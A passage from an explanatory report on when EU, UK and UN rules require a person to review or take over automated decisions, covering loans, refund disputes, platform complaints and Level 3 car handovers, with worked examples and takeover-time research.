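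The directive handles the loss of existing credit differently. Under Article 24, a lender must announce any reduction or cancellation of an overdraft at least 30 days before it takes effect. This gives the customer time to complain or find other credit before a payment fails. The article does not require a person to review the cut, and a complaint does not extend the 30 days. If software alone decided on the cut and the effect is serious, the GDPR's safeguards may help.

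People can also correct some errors before they apply for a loan. Member states must ensure that consumers learn within 30 days when someone registers arrears against them in a credit database, and that they can challenge the entry. If a lender rejects an application because of a database check, it must tell the applicant the result of the check and the categories of data it took into account.

The rules apply from 20 November 2026, but a borrower normally has to rely on the national law that implements them. National preparations have been uneven:

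- Legal 500's *Consumer Credit Directive II (CCD2)* (2026) reports that Irish regulations took effect on that date, with extra duties for automated assessments.
- Germany passed its act in May, and Mittelstand Cafe's *Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung nach CCD II* (2026) notes that it adds rights to explanation and review.
- Greek law applies from the same day, according to Bernitsas' *Greece’s New Consumer Credit Framework Is Now In Force* (2026).
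- The Dutch bill passed the lower house only on 6 October and was still awaiting final approval on 30 October, when Loyens & Loeff's *Status CCD II* (2026) appeared.

CNA's *EU infringements against Cyprus on tax and consumer credit agreements* reports that the European Commission sent formal notices to 23 member states for failing to notify it of full implementation. caleaeuropeana.ro's *Noi norme europene pentru creditele de consum se aplică din 20 noiembrie* (2026) explains that existing contracts generally stay under the old rules, with some exceptions for open-ended credit.

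### Buying a financial service through a chatbot

Directive 2023/2673 covers financial services sold at a distance. If the trader uses online tools such as chatbots or automated advice, the consumer can request and obtain "human intervention" before signing the contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2673* (2023) gives 19 June 2026 as the date from which the rules apply.

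Under the preamble, in the version published by the Council of the EU, human contact before the contract must be free and available during the trader's business hours. Justified cases after the contract could include a renewal, major difficulties for the consumer or the need for further explanation of the terms. The person must use the same language as the information given before the contract.

This person has a narrower job than a loan reviewer. According to the European Parliament's summary, the purpose is to help consumers understand how the contract will affect their finances. An employee who explains the interest rate clearly may satisfy the rule without having authority to change an automated decision. In this report, that counts as human contact, and it becomes human intervention only if the employee can change the outcome.

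A consumer who questions a chatbot at 20:00 may have to wait until morning for an employee, but can put off signing. Waiting does no harm unless the offer expires overnight. A trader that limits its offers to a few hours would undermine the right to human intervention, so the offer should stay open until an employee has had a chance to answer.

The right probably does not help our loan applicant. It belongs to an article on "adequate explanations", which, under Article 16d(5), does not apply where another EU law has its own rules on such explanations for a particular financial service. The Consumer Credit Directive has such rules in Article 12, without a right to a human at that stage. The right's place in the article suggests that it is excluded too, though one could argue that human contact is a separate right that still applies. The right should matter more for services without their own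 explanation rules, perhaps including an unsecured loan of €120,000 that falls outside the credit directive. In any case, an applicant whom the lender has already refused has no proposed contract to discuss.

### Has Article 22 been too hard to enforce?

OQ's case supports the criticism that Article 22 protects people less in practice than its text suggests. She complained to the data protection authority in Hesse in October 2018. It rejected her complaint in June 2020, she appealed, and the CJEU ruled in December 2023. SCHUFA says it had erased the disputed score by then. Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* describes the judgment as the Court's first on the article, which had applied for five and a half years.

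Besides facing a delay, an applicant rarely sees whether a person judged her case or approved the refusal without reviewing it. When several companies are involved, each can blame another. People must then spend time and money finding out whether Article 22 applies before anyone considers whether the refusal was right.

SCHUFA removed some of the obstacles to enforcing Article 22. Because the article is a prohibition, a regulator can act without waiting for a refused borrower to complain. The broad meaning of "decision" makes it harder for companies to avoid the rule by dividing the process among themselves. The CJEU also confirmed that courts can fully review a data protection authority's decision on a complaint, including a decision to dismiss it.

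Regulators can step in before a system affects anyone. An account on Issuu, a document-sharing site, describes a case from the 2019 annual report of Saxony's data protection authority. The state chancellery wanted to have software rank job applicants and to choose whom to interview from the ranking alone. The authority concluded that the planned decisions lacked meaningful human intervention. This is one second-hand example, so it doesn't show how often regulators act this early.

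The critics are right about speed and detection, but enforcement need not depend on individual complaints. A regulator's threat can persuade lenders to involve people earlier, which helps future applicants but will not get this applicant her loan by Friday. The notice and review under the Consumer Credit Directive are more promising for her, because she does not first have to prove that the decision was solely automated. Under the UK rules she would still have to prove this, since the safeguards in Article 22C apply only if there was no meaningful human involvement.

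### The moments compared

The European Commission has proposed changes to Article 22, but the table gives the rules as they stand.

| Rule | Trigger | When a person must be available | Is the decision suspended meanwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22(1), no exception | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Before the decision, taking a meaningful part | Software may not decide alone |
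| GDPR Article 22(2) and (3), contract or consent | The same kind of decision, under one of these exceptions | Afterwards, on request | No |
| GDPR Article 22(2)(b), authorised by law | The same kind of decision, under a law with safeguards | As that law provides, at least on request | Only if that law says so |
| GDPR Article 22 after SCHUFA | A credit score on which a lender draws strongly | At the agency: before it issues the score, or afterwards on request if an exception applies | No, if an exception applies |
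| UK GDPR Article 22C | A significant decision taken without meaningful human involvement | Afterwards, on request; regulations may set the timing | No |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing | After the assessment, on request | No |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 24(3) | A lender reduces or cancels an overdraft | This rule requires no person | The cut waits at least 30 days, whether or not anyone reviews it |
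| Directive 2023/2673, Article 16d(3) | A trader uses online tools to sell a financial service | Before the contract, on request; afterwards in justified cases | No, but the consumer can delay signing |

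## Complaints and disputes: human review after the outcome

A refused refund may be too minor to fall under Article 22 of the GDPR. The customer then depends on complaint and dispute rules, most of which bring in a person late or not at all.

Suppose a man in Lisbon pays an online shop €90 for a coat that never arrives. On Monday 2 October 2028, the shop's software refuses him a refund because the courier recorded a delivery. He complains at once, the shop rejects his complaint on 16 October, and he turns to a dispute body the same day. The example is set in October 2028 because the EU's rules on automated dispute outcomes will not apply until September of that year.

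### Getting past the shop

The EU's 2013 ADR Directive mainly regulates dispute bodies. It does not set a deadline for the shop's own answer to a complaint or require a person to give it, so the directive would allow the software that refused the refund to reject the complaint too.

However, the shop will find it harder to keep the customer at this stage. A dispute body may turn away a consumer who has not first tried to settle the matter with the trader, and some traders make that step long and awkward. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2025/2647 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which amends the 2013 directive, rules out "disproportionate rules about the format or substance of such contact". Its preamble gives as examples multiple mandatory steps and having to prove contact with a particular department. A shop that counts a complaint only after the customer has worked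 through four chatbot menus would probably break this rule.

The shop can still refuse to take part. ADR remains voluntary, as EAPIL's *Directive (EU) 2025/2647 Amending the ADR Framework for Consumer Disputes* points out, although member states may make it compulsory for traders. Where it is voluntary, the shop will normally have to tell the dispute body whether it will take part within 20 working days, or 30 if the body extends the period. If the shop does not reply, the body may treat that as a refusal and close the case. The man then never reaches the stage where he could ask for a human reviewer.

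### The right to a human reviewer

Suppose the shop agrees to take part on 13 November. The next day, the dispute body's software compares the complaint with the courier's record and rejects the complaint.

The amended Article 5(2) gives the body three duties when it uses automated means in its decision-making:

- Under point (d)(i), it must tell both parties in advance, in a clear and accessible way, that it uses them.
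- Under point (d)(ii), it must ensure that both parties have the right to request a review of the outcome by a natural person from the body.
- Under point (e), it must tell them about that right.

Like the Consumer Credit Directive, these rules are not limited to decisions made solely by automated means. Recital 21, in the preamble, describes the decision-making process as actions that influence whether the body takes a case or how the case ends. It excludes purely administrative or technical tasks. The parties can therefore ask for a review if software rates the strength of each claim, even when a caseworker then writes the decision, but not if the software only assigns file numbers.

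Some tools are harder to classify. A program that summarises forty pages of evidence looks administrative, but it influences the outcome if it leaves out the man's photograph of an empty doorstep. A cautious dispute body would treat the program as part of its decision-making.

Recital 21 covers the decision whether to take a case because a refusal can do as much damage as a wrong outcome. National rules may let dispute bodies reject complaints that are frivolous, filed too late, or above or below a set value. The body must explain a refusal within three weeks, but the member state does not have to provide another body that will hear the case. If software wrongly labels the coat complaint frivolous, the man may be unable to resolve it through ADR.

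The wording of the right may not cover a dispute body's refusal to take a case. Article 5(2) provides for review of "the outcome of the ADR procedure", and the body could argue that a case it never accepted had no procedure and therefore no outcome. Recital 21 supports the opposite reading, but a recital can only help interpret a right, not create one. National lawmakers could remove the doubt by stating that a refusal counts as an outcome.

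The reviewer must meet the requirements of Article 6(1). These include knowledge and skills in resolving consumer disputes, a general understanding of law and, for cross-border cases, of private international law, which determines which country's law applies. The reviewer must not take instructions from either side or receive pay that depends on the result, and must disclose conflicts of interest. Dispute bodies will also have to provide the necessary training. None of these requirements concerns the software, so a reviewer may be well qualified to judge the dispute without knowing which mistakes the system tends to make.

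The directive has been in force since 19 January 2026, but member states have until 20 March 2028 to adopt national rules and must apply them from 20 September 2028. (The AI Act may add separate duties for some dispute bodies' systems.)

### What the directive leaves open

The directive gives the man a right to a review without specifying much about how it must work.

The directive sets no separate time limit for human review. Dispute bodies must normally deliver an outcome within 90 calendar days of receiving the complete file, and they can extend this for highly complex disputes. One could argue that the review is part of the procedure and must fit into the same 90 days, but a dispute body could answer that it met the deadline when its software produced the first outcome.

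No provision suspends the outcome during a review. The shop has the same right to a review as the customer, so if the software had awarded him €90, the shop could have requested one and perhaps delayed payment for weeks. A national rule that suspended every outcome would protect people from wrong rejections, but it would also let traders postpone paying by requesting a review.

A reviewer could look at all the evidence and make a new decision, or only check whether the software's result was reasonable. In the coat case, the second kind of review might fail even with a careful reviewer, because relying on a courier's record is reasonable and the mistake shows only if someone compares the courier's photograph with the man's front door. The directive does not specify whether the man can submit new evidence at this point, or whether a reviewer can leave him worse off.

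The reviewer must come from the dispute body but need not be new to the case. A caseworker who accepted the software's recommendation could apparently review that same decision a few days later.

Member states can settle all of this themselves, since the directive lets them exceed its minimum standards for consumer protection. A dispute body that wants its reviews to be meaningful could act without waiting for them, by promising that a different person will look at the evidence afresh within, say, ten working days.

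### Harm from the refusal and harm from the dispute outcome

A dispute body cannot intervene until the shop refuses the refund, because there is no dispute before then. But the man suffers two harms with different causes, and a reviewer can still prevent part of the second.

By the time the dispute body's software rejects his complaint on 14 November, he has been without his €90 for 43 days because of the shop's decision. If the software had found in his favour and the shop had paid at once, the delay would have ended there. If he asks for a review, a person overturns the rejection on 14 December, and the shop pays that day, he will have waited 73 days. The wrong dispute outcome accounts for 30 of those days, as well as the work of asking for a review. If he had given up in November, he would have lost his best chance of getting the money back because of that outcome.

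How early the review comes in relation to this second harm depends on what kind of outcome the software produces:

- *A rejection* takes effect at once, since he remains without the money. A review can shorten the harm but not prevent it.
- *A proposed settlement* changes little until the parties accept it. If the software proposes €30, he has a reasonable period to think it over. A reviewer who corrects the proposal to €90 in that time prevents the harm. Once he has accepted €30, it may be too late.
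- *A binding decision* may take away his chance to go to court. It can bind him only if the body told him so in advance and he specifically accepted this, but he may have accepted before he knew how good the software was.

The claim that people can intervene only after harm is therefore true of the shop's refusal and of a rejection by the dispute body, but not always of a proposed settlement. People can intervene before a settlement causes harm if the review finishes before the deadline for accepting it. A body that offers settlements could guarantee this by pausing the deadline whenever someone requests a review.

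If the limitation period for a court claim expires during a non-binding ADR procedure, EU law protects the consumer from losing the claim for that reason. It is also unclear whether this protection covers a later review, so relying on it is risky for a consumer close to the limit.

### Online platforms: a person at the complaint stage

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries, requires human involvement one step sooner. Article 20 of the text that the Council of the EU published requires online platforms to offer users a free complaint system for at least six months after certain decisions. Under Article 20(6), suitably qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints, and platforms may not use software alone to make them.

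A user who complains does not have to ask separately for human review. But under the ADR Directive, the shop's software could refuse the man in Lisbon, and the dispute body's software could then reject his complaint, before he has any right to human review.

Article 20 of the DSA would not help the customer get his €90 back, because it covers decisions about content that a platform considers illegal or contrary to its terms, such as removing a post or suspending the account that published it. A marketplace that deletes his review of the shop must let him complain through a system with qualified staff, but the DSA places no such duty on the shop that keeps his money. Micro and small platforms are mostly exempt from the complaint-system duty.

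A duty to supervise could also allow minimal human review. An employee might read every complaint or only oversee software that answers thousands a day. The second arrangement could breach the ban on purely automated decisions, but Article 20 does not specify how much attention each complaint needs.

The platform's original decision also stays in force while the complaint is pending. If the complaint shows that the decision was wrong, the platform must reverse it without undue delay. Schwemer and Koivisto observe in *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that a duty to review at this stage implies that everything before it may be automatic. They doubt that a later review is enough to correct errors or prevent harm from automated removals. A trader whose listing is removed in the week before Christmas, for example, may lose sales before the platform reverses its decision.

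A user who loses can go to a certified outside body, which normally has 90 days to decide and cannot bind either side. The user can also go to court at any stage.

### UK financial firms: a deadline, but no guaranteed person

If the man lived in Leeds and his bank had refused to refund a payment he never authorised, the bank would have to handle his complaint under the rules of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial firms. The FCA's *DISP 1.4 Complaints resolution rules* require a firm to investigate "competently, diligently and impartially", assess the complaint fairly, offer redress where appropriate and explain its decision. They don't mention software or a human decision-maker, so a bank can apparently automate the answer if the result meets these standards.

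The rules are much firmer about time. The FCA's *DISP 1.6 Complaints time limit rules* require a firm to send a final response within eight weeks, or to explain why it cannot and tell the customer that they may now go to the Financial Ombudsman Service. For complaints covered by the payment services rules, the limit is 15 business days, or 35 in exceptional circumstances. A customer can therefore take an unanswered complaint to an outside body, whereas a slow review under the ADR Directive has no such consequence.

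The Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) told an FCA review of AI that it uses AI to help staff identify the main issues in a case faster "whilst decisions remain human". It asked the FCA for guidance reinforcing that consumers can request human review when AI has influenced an outcome, and for clarity on how cases should reach a person when no person was involved. The FCA's final report, known as the Mills Review, appeared in July. Freshfields' *The Mills Review* (2026) says it proposes no AI-specific regulation, and A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026) says a publication on good and poor practice is expected later this year.

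| | EU dispute body, from September 2028 | Online platform under the DSA | UK financial firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a person must be involved | When either party asks for a review of the outcome | When the platform decides a user's complaint | No specific requirement in the complaint rules |
| Time limit | 90 days for the outcome, extendable; none for the review | Timely handling; reversal without undue delay | Eight weeks, or usually 15 business days for payment complaints |
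| Does the decision wait? | No rule requires it | No | No |
| Next step | Court, unless the consumer has accepted a binding outcome | Outside body or court | Financial Ombudsman Service |

An advantage of the FCA's duty to investigate diligently is that a qualified person who approves a rejection in ten seconds might breach it, even though they would satisfy a rule that requires only a person. Such a breach is hard to prove from outside the firm, because a customer can easily see that a deadline has passed but seldom how the firm reached its answer.

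### How many mistakes a review on request corrects

Even good reviewers can correct only the cases that people bring to them. Suppose a company's software refuses 10,000 refunds and 400 of the refusals are wrong. If 5% of the wrongly refused customers ask for a review, reviewers see 20 of the mistakes. If they catch 60% of those, they correct 12, or 3% of the 400. The company keeps the €34,920 it owes the other 388 customers, at €90 each.

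The general formula is:

*share of mistakes corrected = share of affected people who ask × share of mistakes that reviewers catch*

All these figures are hypothetical, but changing them shows which improvement would matter most.

| Arrangement | Wrong refusals corrected, out of 400 |
|---|---|
| 5% ask, reviewers catch 60% | 12 (3%) |
| 5% ask, reviewers catch every mistake | 20 (5%) |
| 20% ask, reviewers catch 60% | 48 (12%) |
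| A person checks all 10,000 refusals first and catches 60% | 240 (60%) |

Perfect reviewers would help only eight more people. Getting more customers to ask for a review would help 36 more, and a company could do that cheaply by putting a review button in the refusal message. Checking every refusal would help the most people, but it would take 1,000 hours at six minutes a case. It would also probably catch fewer than 60% of the errors, partly because staff would get tired and partly because they wouldn't have the evidence that customers send in with complaints.

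Later stages cannot make up for how few customers ask for a review. Eight of the 20 who asked were wrongly turned down again. Even if all eight went to a dispute body and won, the total number of corrected decisions would rise only to 20. The other 380 customers never contacted the company, and a dispute body may turn them away for that reason.

The company's statistics could still look reassuring. Suppose 1% of the 9,600 correctly refused customers also ask for a review, and reviewers uphold all of those refusals. That makes 116 reviews and 12 reversals in total. The company could truthfully report that its reviewers upheld about 90% of contested refusals, but that figure leaves out the 388 people it still owes.

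### What the real figures show

Nobody seems to have published reversal rates for automated refund refusals. The best data come from content moderation under the DSA. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. Outside bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

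Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, compiled the largest platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025. Where they disclosed the results, they had fully or partly reversed 39.1% of 45.3 million complaints. The rate varied widely:

- SHEIN reversed 93.5%, Google Shopping 90.3% and Amazon 67.1%. Maynard thinks that many of these cases were product listings that the companies restored on a second look.
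- TikTok reversed 46.2%.
- YouTube reversed 9.6%.
- Google Search reported 17.8 million complaints but did not disclose how they ended.

These rates do not measure how often the platforms were wrong overall, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case. A low rate may mean accurate decisions, many hopeless complaints or reviewers who rarely change anything. The rate also depends on whether duplicate appeals are counted. *Report Appeals* shows that Automattic, which owns Tumblr, approved 43% of the appeals it received, or 52% when duplicates are excluded.

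Few people take a dispute beyond the internal complaint. Maynard counts 14,989 disputes submitted to outside bodies in that half-year, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints decided. Of the 7,770 that reached a decision, 85.5% went against the platform. Some of the people who stopped after the internal complaint would presumably have won too, though probably at a lower rate, since those who persist are likely to have stronger cases.

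Consumer disputes show a similar drop. Saidova's *Reforming Consumer Alternative Dispute Resolution in the EU* (2025) reports that one in four EU consumers has a problem worth complaining about, but only a small proportion use alternative dispute resolution. The EU's online dispute platform handled around 200 cases a year before it closed in July 2025. These figures make a low request rate for refunds plausible, but they do not establish that 5% is the right rate.

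The new right may not lead to better figures. Dispute bodies must publish reports at least every two years on matters such as the number of disputes, the share they refused to hear and the average time taken. The directive does not require them to report how many people asked for a human review or how often the reviewer changed the outcome, so a body that wants to know whether its reviews work will have to collect those figures itself.

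### Reaching people who do not ask

A successful complaint can help other customers if the company looks for the cause. The FCA's *Treating complainants fairly* (2024) requires firms to take reasonable steps to find and remedy recurring problems. They can do this by analysing what caused complaints and considering whether the same cause affects products nobody has complained about. TLT's *FCA updates complaints and root cause analysis good practice guidance* reports that the FCA updated its guidance on this work in July 2026, drawing on a review of 40 firms.

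In the refund example, this could matter far more than the reviews themselves. Suppose one courier's faulty scanner caused 300 of the 400 wrong refusals. A reviewer who discovers this from one complaint can have the company find every refusal based on that scanner and refund all 300 customers. They would still be paid late, but without having to ask.

Dispute bodies see complaints about many companies and could spot such patterns too. The new directive lets them bundle similar cases if they inform the consumers concerned. But when software decides the bundled cases, one wrong assumption affects everyone in the bundle. A reviewer who corrects one outcome should therefore reopen the others, even though the directive does not require this.

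### The case for waiting until someone asks

Automation can get people their money sooner. According to Recital 21, it is expected to make dispute resolution faster and more consistent, and many small disputes depend on little more than a tracking record and a photograph. If software settles such a dispute in a day, a customer with a valid claim avoids a wait of up to 90 days.

Reviews on request also direct staff to cases where someone knows something the software missed. The man in Lisbon can point out that the door in the courier's photograph is not his. An employee checking the refusal in advance would probably have seen a valid delivery record and approved the refusal.

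Dispute bodies must be free for consumers or charge only a nominal fee, so the cost of human review matters. Saidova expects this review to be complex and resource-intensive, and AI may make it more so by helping people write longer complaints. The Financial Ombudsman Service estimates from an early, small sample that AI contributed to up to 35% of the responses to its initial assessments. AI made some of these responses clearer, but paid representatives have also sent the ombudsman replies of around 200 pages, full of inaccuracies, to provisional decisions of six to eight pages.

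Organisations may respond by restricting complaints, and the DSA sometimes requires them to. A platform must first warn people who often submit manifestly unfounded complaints, and then stop processing their complaints for a reasonable period. Maynard counts 1.65 million such suspensions in half a year, about 1.5 million of them at YouTube. The figures cannot show how many of the people affected also had a valid complaint.

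People can still go to court after most non-binding outcomes, and Mr Moffatt recovered his money from Air Canada at a tribunal. But few people will sue over a €90 coat, so the courts are a much weaker safeguard for small claims, which companies and dispute bodies also have the most reason to automate.

The defence is persuasive when the stakes are low, asking for a person takes one click and the organisation uses each mistake to find similar ones. It does not justify making an automated rejection final before anyone has had a chance to object. The Financial Ombudsman Service already lets both sides respond to an initial assessment before an ombudsman makes a final decision. An EU dispute body could likewise send its software's result to both parties as a draft, give them ten days to ask for a person, and let the result take effect only if neither does. Undisputed cases would still end within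 a fortnight. The man in Lisbon would still have waited 43 days because of the shop, but a person could have corrected the second mistake before it became the outcome.

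## Cars with a driver: handing control back in time

The rules for Level 3 cars give the driver a few seconds to take over and require the car to stop if she doesn't. A dispute body can hold back a draft outcome for ten days while the parties decide whether to object, but a car on a motorway cannot wait that long. The rules place human intervention before the harm, which works only if the system detects its own limits early enough and the driver can respond in the time left.

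The main rule now in force is UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping. When it took effect in 2021, it covered motorway-type roads at up to 60 km/h, and an amendment has allowed speeds of up to 130 km/h since 2023. Its introduction, which MarkLines reproduces, states that the system performs the driving task "instead of the driver" and must manage all situations, including failures. The driver can still override it at any time. (Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) groups No. 157 with driver assistance, but a system that drives instead of the driver belongs at Level 3.)

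### The handover, step by step

Suppose a driver is watching a film on the dashboard screen while her car drives itself at 130 km/h towards the end of the motorway.

1. *The system detects a limit.* This may be something it knew about in advance, such as the end of the motorway, or something unexpected, such as heavy rain or a failed sensor.
2. *It issues a transition demand.* The film goes off automatically and the warnings begin. They must become more insistent within four seconds.
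3. *It checks that she is responding.* If she takes hold of the steering wheel, the system looks for signs of attention, such as a gaze directed mainly at the road ahead, before it hands over.
4. *If she does not respond, it makes a safe stop.* No. 157 calls this a "minimum risk manoeuvre". The car switches on its hazard lights and slows down, normally braking no harder than 4 m/s².

The system keeps driving until the driver has taken over or the car has stopped. The driver can still take over while the car is slowing down.

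### What the ten seconds mean

Under No. 157, the car must wait at least ten seconds after the transition demand before it begins the safe stop. People often mistake this minimum wait for the time the driver has to take over.

When the system can foresee an event, the regulation requires it to issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before reaching the event, even if the driver never reacts. At 130 km/h, the car covers about 361 metres in ten seconds, and braking at 4 m/s² then takes another nine seconds and 163 metres. In this example, the demand must therefore come at least 524 metres before the end of the motorway. This is the earlier timing formula with stopping time added in case the driver doesn't respond.

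An unexpected event may leave less time. If the system first detects a stationary lorry 150 metres ahead, the car will reach it in about four seconds. The system must brake or swerve by itself, because UN Regulation No. 157 makes it responsible for emergency manoeuvres when a collision is imminent. The driver may help if she is looking, but the system cannot be designed to rely on her.

The ten-second rule also has an exception: after a severe failure of the vehicle or the automated system, the safe stop may begin at once. The system must still try to hand over control safely, though it may no longer be able to meet the other requirements. The driver can therefore lose her ten seconds just when the car is least able to drive safely. Waiting would be worse, since a car with failing brakes or sensors should not have to drive on for ten seconds to give her time.

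### Checking that someone is there to answer

A transition demand is useless if the driver is asleep or has climbed into the back. UN Regulation No. 157 therefore requires the car to check that the driver is available before she has to take over. If she leaves her seat for more than a second or unfastens her belt, the system must issue a transition demand.

The system must also look for signs that the driver is awake, such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. If it has not detected at least two different signs in the last 30 seconds, it must treat the driver as unavailable and warn her. If she does not respond, it must issue a transition demand within 15 seconds of the warning.

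If the driver falls asleep immediately after showing those signs, up to 30 seconds can pass before the warning, 15 more before the demand and another 10 before the car begins to slow. At 130 km/h, the car travels almost two kilometres in those 55 seconds. This delay is tolerable only because the system is still driving and is supposed to handle whatever happens in that time.

These checks show that a driver is available, which is a low standard. A driver absorbed in a film blinks and moves her head, so she passes even if she doesn't know what the traffic is doing. The regulation allows this because the transition demand is supposed to give her time to find out.

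### The new UN regulation

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted two broader sets of rules on automated driving, with nearly the same technical content. UN Regulation No. 185 binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. The global regulation, No. 26, is a template that countries such as the United States and China can turn into domestic law, as Inside Global Tech explains.

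Regulation No. 185 can enter into force at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. According to a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, it will count as adopted, and enter into force, after six months unless more than one-fifth of the parties object. A country can still opt out of applying it. The estimate in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, that the rules would enter into force in about a month, was therefore too early for No. 185.

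No. 185 covers more than lane keeping on motorways. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an entry in a catalogue of regulatory documents, lists buses and lorries as well as cars. The regulation divides automated features into those that need a fallback user (ADSF-1) and those that do not (ADSF-2). According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a company that sells vehicle security products, an ADSF-1 feature must check that the user is ready before it hands over control. If nobody is available or the user does not respond, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", the regulation's term for the result of a safe stop.

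The drafters dropped the earlier approach of setting a single number for everyone. Japan's representative explained during the drafting that the rules rely more on audited safety management, a safety case (the manufacturer's structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe) and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the global version sets no quantitative performance requirements. A manufacturer therefore has to show that the people who will use the car have enough time to take back control, which could mean more than ten seconds for a sleepy passenger on a long trip, or less in slow traffic.

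The choice of test drivers matters because an engineer who expects a demand to take over will probably respond faster than a tired commuter who has forgotten what the signal means. Draft guidance from April 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, calls for manufacturers to test people whose skills and behaviour reflect those of the expected users, and not only engineers. It also encourages manufacturers to justify the number of participants.

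### How No. 185 judges attention

Before it gives up control, the system has to establish that the user is "suitably engaged". Under the adopted text, this involves touching the steering wheel and looking at "the driving task relevant area". The draft guidance divides that area into the windscreen, the left and right windows, the three mirrors and the instrument display. Depending on the feature and the situation, the user may need to have looked at only one of these zones or at several.

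The flexibility makes sense because a driver about to change lanes should check a mirror, while one in a queue mainly needs to see the car in front. But someone who has looked only at the instrument display may have read the demand to take over without seeing the road. A manufacturer that accepts a glance at one zone should be able to explain why that zone was enough.

Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, proposed several changes in October 2026. GlobalAutoRegs lists them as proposals, so none of them is yet part of the regulation:

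- The user would have to be in a physical position to operate the controls and have shown an appropriate response to the handover. This would replace the test of touching the wheel.
- The car would have to make a safe stop if the user is not suitably engaged when the time runs out.
- The car would reduce its control gradually as the user takes over, and could take it back if the user is not driving safely.
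- Films and other activities that the car allows only during automated driving would stop when the handover begins, as No. 157 already requires for its displays.
- An advance notice telling the user to get ready would not count as the start of the handover.

When a car is due to leave the motorway in three minutes, it could prompt the driver to put down her laptop and look around, without starting the countdown to a stop. This could help a great deal, because she would already have noticed and understood much of the situation before the transition demand arrived.

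### Driver assistance: no handover at all

A Level 2 car never takes over the driving task, so it has no control to hand back. UN Regulation No. 171 covers these systems. Its text on EUR-Lex states that they "support – but do not replace – a driver", and that responsibility for control does not pass to the system. The driver must notice the system's mistakes and correct them immediately, whether or not the car warns her.

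A Level 2 car can feel much like a Level 3 car, particularly if it lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. The *ADAS user attentiveness report*, an evidence review from the University of Leeds, describes such systems in North America, which use cameras to detect inattentive drivers and prompt them to look back at the road. In January 2026, a UN working party endorsed rules that allow more capable assistance in Europe. In *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026), ETSC objects that a driver who is only monitoring cannot step in within a split second, and that watching the road does not prove a driver is ready to intervene.

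*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) supports the second point. In the experiment, 76 people supervised a highly reliable assisted car on a test track for about half an hour before meeting an obstacle it would not avoid, either a stationary car or a large bag. Twenty-one people (28%) hit the obstacle even though they were looking ahead. Many had apparently assumed that their car would deal with it.

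| | Driver assistance (No. 171) | Automated lane keeping (No. 157) | Automated driving with a fallback user (No. 185) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who watches the road | The driver, throughout | The system, until the driver takes over | The system, until the user takes over |
| Time to take over | None: the driver must correct mistakes at once | At least ten seconds before a safe stop begins, except after a severe failure | No general figure; the manufacturer must justify it |
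| What happens if the person does not respond | Warnings, then the system tries to stop the car | Safe stop | Safe stop |

### How long drivers really take

Drivers took back control in well under ten seconds on average, but some took longer. *Determinants of Take-Over Time From Automated Driving* (2019), by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, combined 129 studies of cars at Level 2 or higher. The studies' mean takeover times averaged about 2.7 seconds, but they ranged from less than one second to almost 20.

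Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already experienced a takeover in the experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration. They took longer when they were holding a device or doing something that occupied their eyes. Age had no consistent effect. Zhang and colleagues also found that the mean and standard deviation of response times rose together, so a condition that slows the average driver also tends to produce more very slow responses.

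Drivers take over faster when the situation is urgent, so a short average takeover time doesn't show that a short warning is enough. In many experiments, an obstacle appeared a few seconds ahead and people had to hurry. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) removed that pressure. Twenty-six people drove a simulated motorway at 70 mph (113 km/h) and were repeatedly prompted to take over when nothing dangerous was happening. In one condition they sat without another task, and in the other they read a magazine.

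| | Median | Fastest | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other task | about 4.6 s | 2.0 s | 25.7 s |
| Reading | about 6.1 s | 3.2 s | 21.0 s |

Both medians are well under ten seconds, but the slowest responses took more than 20. If a No. 157 car travelling at 130 km/h began braking at the full 4 m/s² ten seconds after the demand, it would stop 19 seconds after the demand, before either of the two slowest drivers had taken hold of the wheel.

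Suppose a fleet issues 100,000 transition demands a day and only 2% of drivers need more than ten seconds to respond. Then 2,000 cars a day would begin a safe stop, many of them on motorways. Nobody could tell this from an average response time, whether it was three seconds or six. Manufacturers should therefore report the slowest 1% or 5% of responses, and count drivers who never responded in those figures.

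Eriksson and Stanton's slowest drivers might have been faster in an emergency, since they had no reason to hurry. But a sample of 26 people who knew they were in an experiment is unlikely to include the full range of tired, confused or sleeping drivers. The study shows that long delays happen but gives only a rough idea of how often.

A driver can also take over quickly and still drive badly. In *"Take Over!"* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues gave people in a simulator either five or seven seconds to take over before they reached an obstacle. Those with five seconds decided faster but generally drove worse. In *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after the automation switched off.

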